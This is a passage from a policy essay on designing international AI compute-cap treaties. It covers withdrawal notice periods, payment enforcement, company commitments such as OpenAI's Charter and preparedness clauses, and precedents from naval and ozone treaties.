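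Most arms control treaties permit such an exit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty let a country leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. In an AI treaty, a breakthrough that triggers the cap would be such an event.

A's protection depends on the notice period. The last two columns of the table give the chance of arrival within each notice period, for governments that expect arrival in three and in fifteen years on average. The calculations use a constant yearly chance of arrival and apply each treaty's notice period to AI.

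| Agreement | Duration | Notice | Three-year forecast | Fifteen-year forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | 49% | 12% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | 3 months | 8% | 2% |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | 15% | 3% |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | 12 months | 28% | 6% |
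| Proposal by Finke | 5 years, then a 2-year extension or an end | 4 months | 11% | 2% |

Notice periods therefore suit the same kind of trade. A forecasts that lengthening the notice from four months to twelve would add 18 percentage points of protection, while B forecasts that it would add only 4 points to B's risk of being stuck in the treaty. B gives up little by offering a long notice period, and A should be glad to concede something in return.

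Countries have left treaties when the weapon in question became useful to them. Japan gave notice under the Washington treaty in December 1934, and the limits on battleships ended two years later. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when it wanted to build the defences that the treaty prohibited. Its stated reasons were that the treaty stopped it from protecting Americans against terrorists and rogue states, and that the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the technology was not the only cause. A government can also exploit a notice period. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the announcement a day before it took effect, and claimed in 2003 that only one day of notice remained.

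Scher and colleagues try to make leaving pointless. A state withdrawing from their proposed treaty would have to remove or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, under international supervision. It would still face sabotage or military strikes if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms would keep a sceptic in the treaty once the event looked near, but they might also discourage it from signing, since a government that expects decades of ordinary AI business would be giving up its only way out.

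Finke would allow withdrawal with four months' notice, mainly because a country outside the agreement might buy enough chips to catch up. Four months is the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. A four-month notice period is at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements studied by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, so it is short but not unusual.

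### Payment without a court

Which side is tempted to cheat depends on when A pays. If A pays at signing, B can take the money and leave. If A instead promises to pay in 2028 provided no system has passed, A will be tempted to default, because by then it will have learned that its fears were premature and that it owes 5 for nothing. Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI in bad faith, and preferred to lose the clause rather than rely on a lawsuit, a remedy governments do not have.

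A could instead deposit the payment with a third party when it signs. Scher and colleagues mention several mechanisms for chips that their draft leaves out. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its data centres. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, or the parties could put key data centres in third countries that could seize them. All of these would penalise a breach without a court, but each also gives the rival a weapon. A government that expects advanced AI soon would see the shutdown switch as a threat to what it believes will be its most valuable asset.

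Instead of paying money, the payer could ease a restriction it controls. Washington might agree to relax its export controls by a fixed amount if no system had passed the test by 2028. Nobody would have to hold the money, but Washington could still refuse when the date came, so China would probably want part of the relief in advance.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Companies have written similar clauses about each other. OpenAI's 2018 Charter says the company will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. It says a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

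If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a better-than-even chance of arrival within two years means an average wait of less than 2.9 years. A company that expects a rival to succeed in three years on average would put the two-year chance at 49 per cent and could keep competing. The trigger depends on OpenAI's own forecast of a rival's progress and its own view of the rival's values, so outsiders cannot establish that it has been met. The more sceptical OpenAI is about its rivals, the less the promise constrains it.

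The promise's current status is unclear. It was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but Altman's *Our principles* (2026), which sets out five principles for the company, leaves it out. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In the closest passage of the new text, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects on safety before going further, but this does not oblige it to stop competing.

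Altman published the principles on 26 April 2026, one day before the revised Microsoft deal. Both promises were easy to make when AGI seemed remote, and both weakened once leading companies expected it by about 2028. Altman gives a different reason. He says that no single company should control AGI and that OpenAI should spread the technology widely, a view that fits badly with handing the lead to one rival.

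Other company rules loosen when a rival is careless. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI confirms the change in risk and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision. Such a clause lets a cautious company promise more, because it will not be held to strict rules while others overtake it. But it also means that the least careful company can free all the others from their commitments. A company with a short timeline may also invoke the clause earlier, since it will be quicker to conclude that a rival is about to trigger it.

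The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose. The clause protected the signatories from being outgunned, but it also let Japan undo the restriction for everyone by refusing it.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with limits that loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity can be measured, but a laboratory could still submit a weaker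 model than its best. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Settling the conditions later

Governments that cannot agree on a trigger can set a date for choosing one. Koremenos argued in 2001 that countries limit the length of a treaty when they do not know how its benefits will be divided, so that they can renegotiate once they know. Her main case was the 25-year term of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five-year ban on bombing from balloons had similarly postponed a disagreement.

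Finke applies this approach to a compute cap. A new organisation would spend five years working out conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The parties would then have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. None of the eight treaties in Finke's survey specifies what would have to be achieved for its limits to lapse, so there is little precedent.

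Finke assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s and have similar beliefs about AI's economic benefits. Finke still expects some to worry more than others, so the plan leaves final approval to the parties rather than the organisation.

If the signatories are A and B, the plan gives B the advantage in year five, because extending the cap needs both signatures. B can end it by refusing, so A will have to offer B something new for each extension. Five quiet years will not settle their argument either, because B will say that AI was never close and A will say that the cap worked. Koremenos found that a short term is less useful when outside influences make it hard to tell how an agreement is working, and here the cap itself makes it hard to tell. A would do better with a cap that continues until both agree to lift it, though B would want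 more in return.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, went furthest in letting limits change. If its parties fail to reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten controls on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member without new ratification. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. By 1992 the parties had brought forward a complete phase-out to 1996. A government that doubted the science in 1987 could accept the milder target and expect it to stay, while a more worried one could expect the evidence to lead to stricter limits. Cheaper substitutes, as well as the voting rule, helped speed the phase-out.

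An AI cap needs regular tightening even more, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues would let a technical body revise the limits, subject to a veto by the Executive Council, and would hold a review conference every three years. Amendments to the treaty would need the Council's consensus, so a majority could not outvote a sceptical Washington or Beijing, although it could under the Montreal Protocol. If either could use the veto alone, a government that thought advanced AI was still far away could keep the cap unchanged while better algorithms made it less effective.
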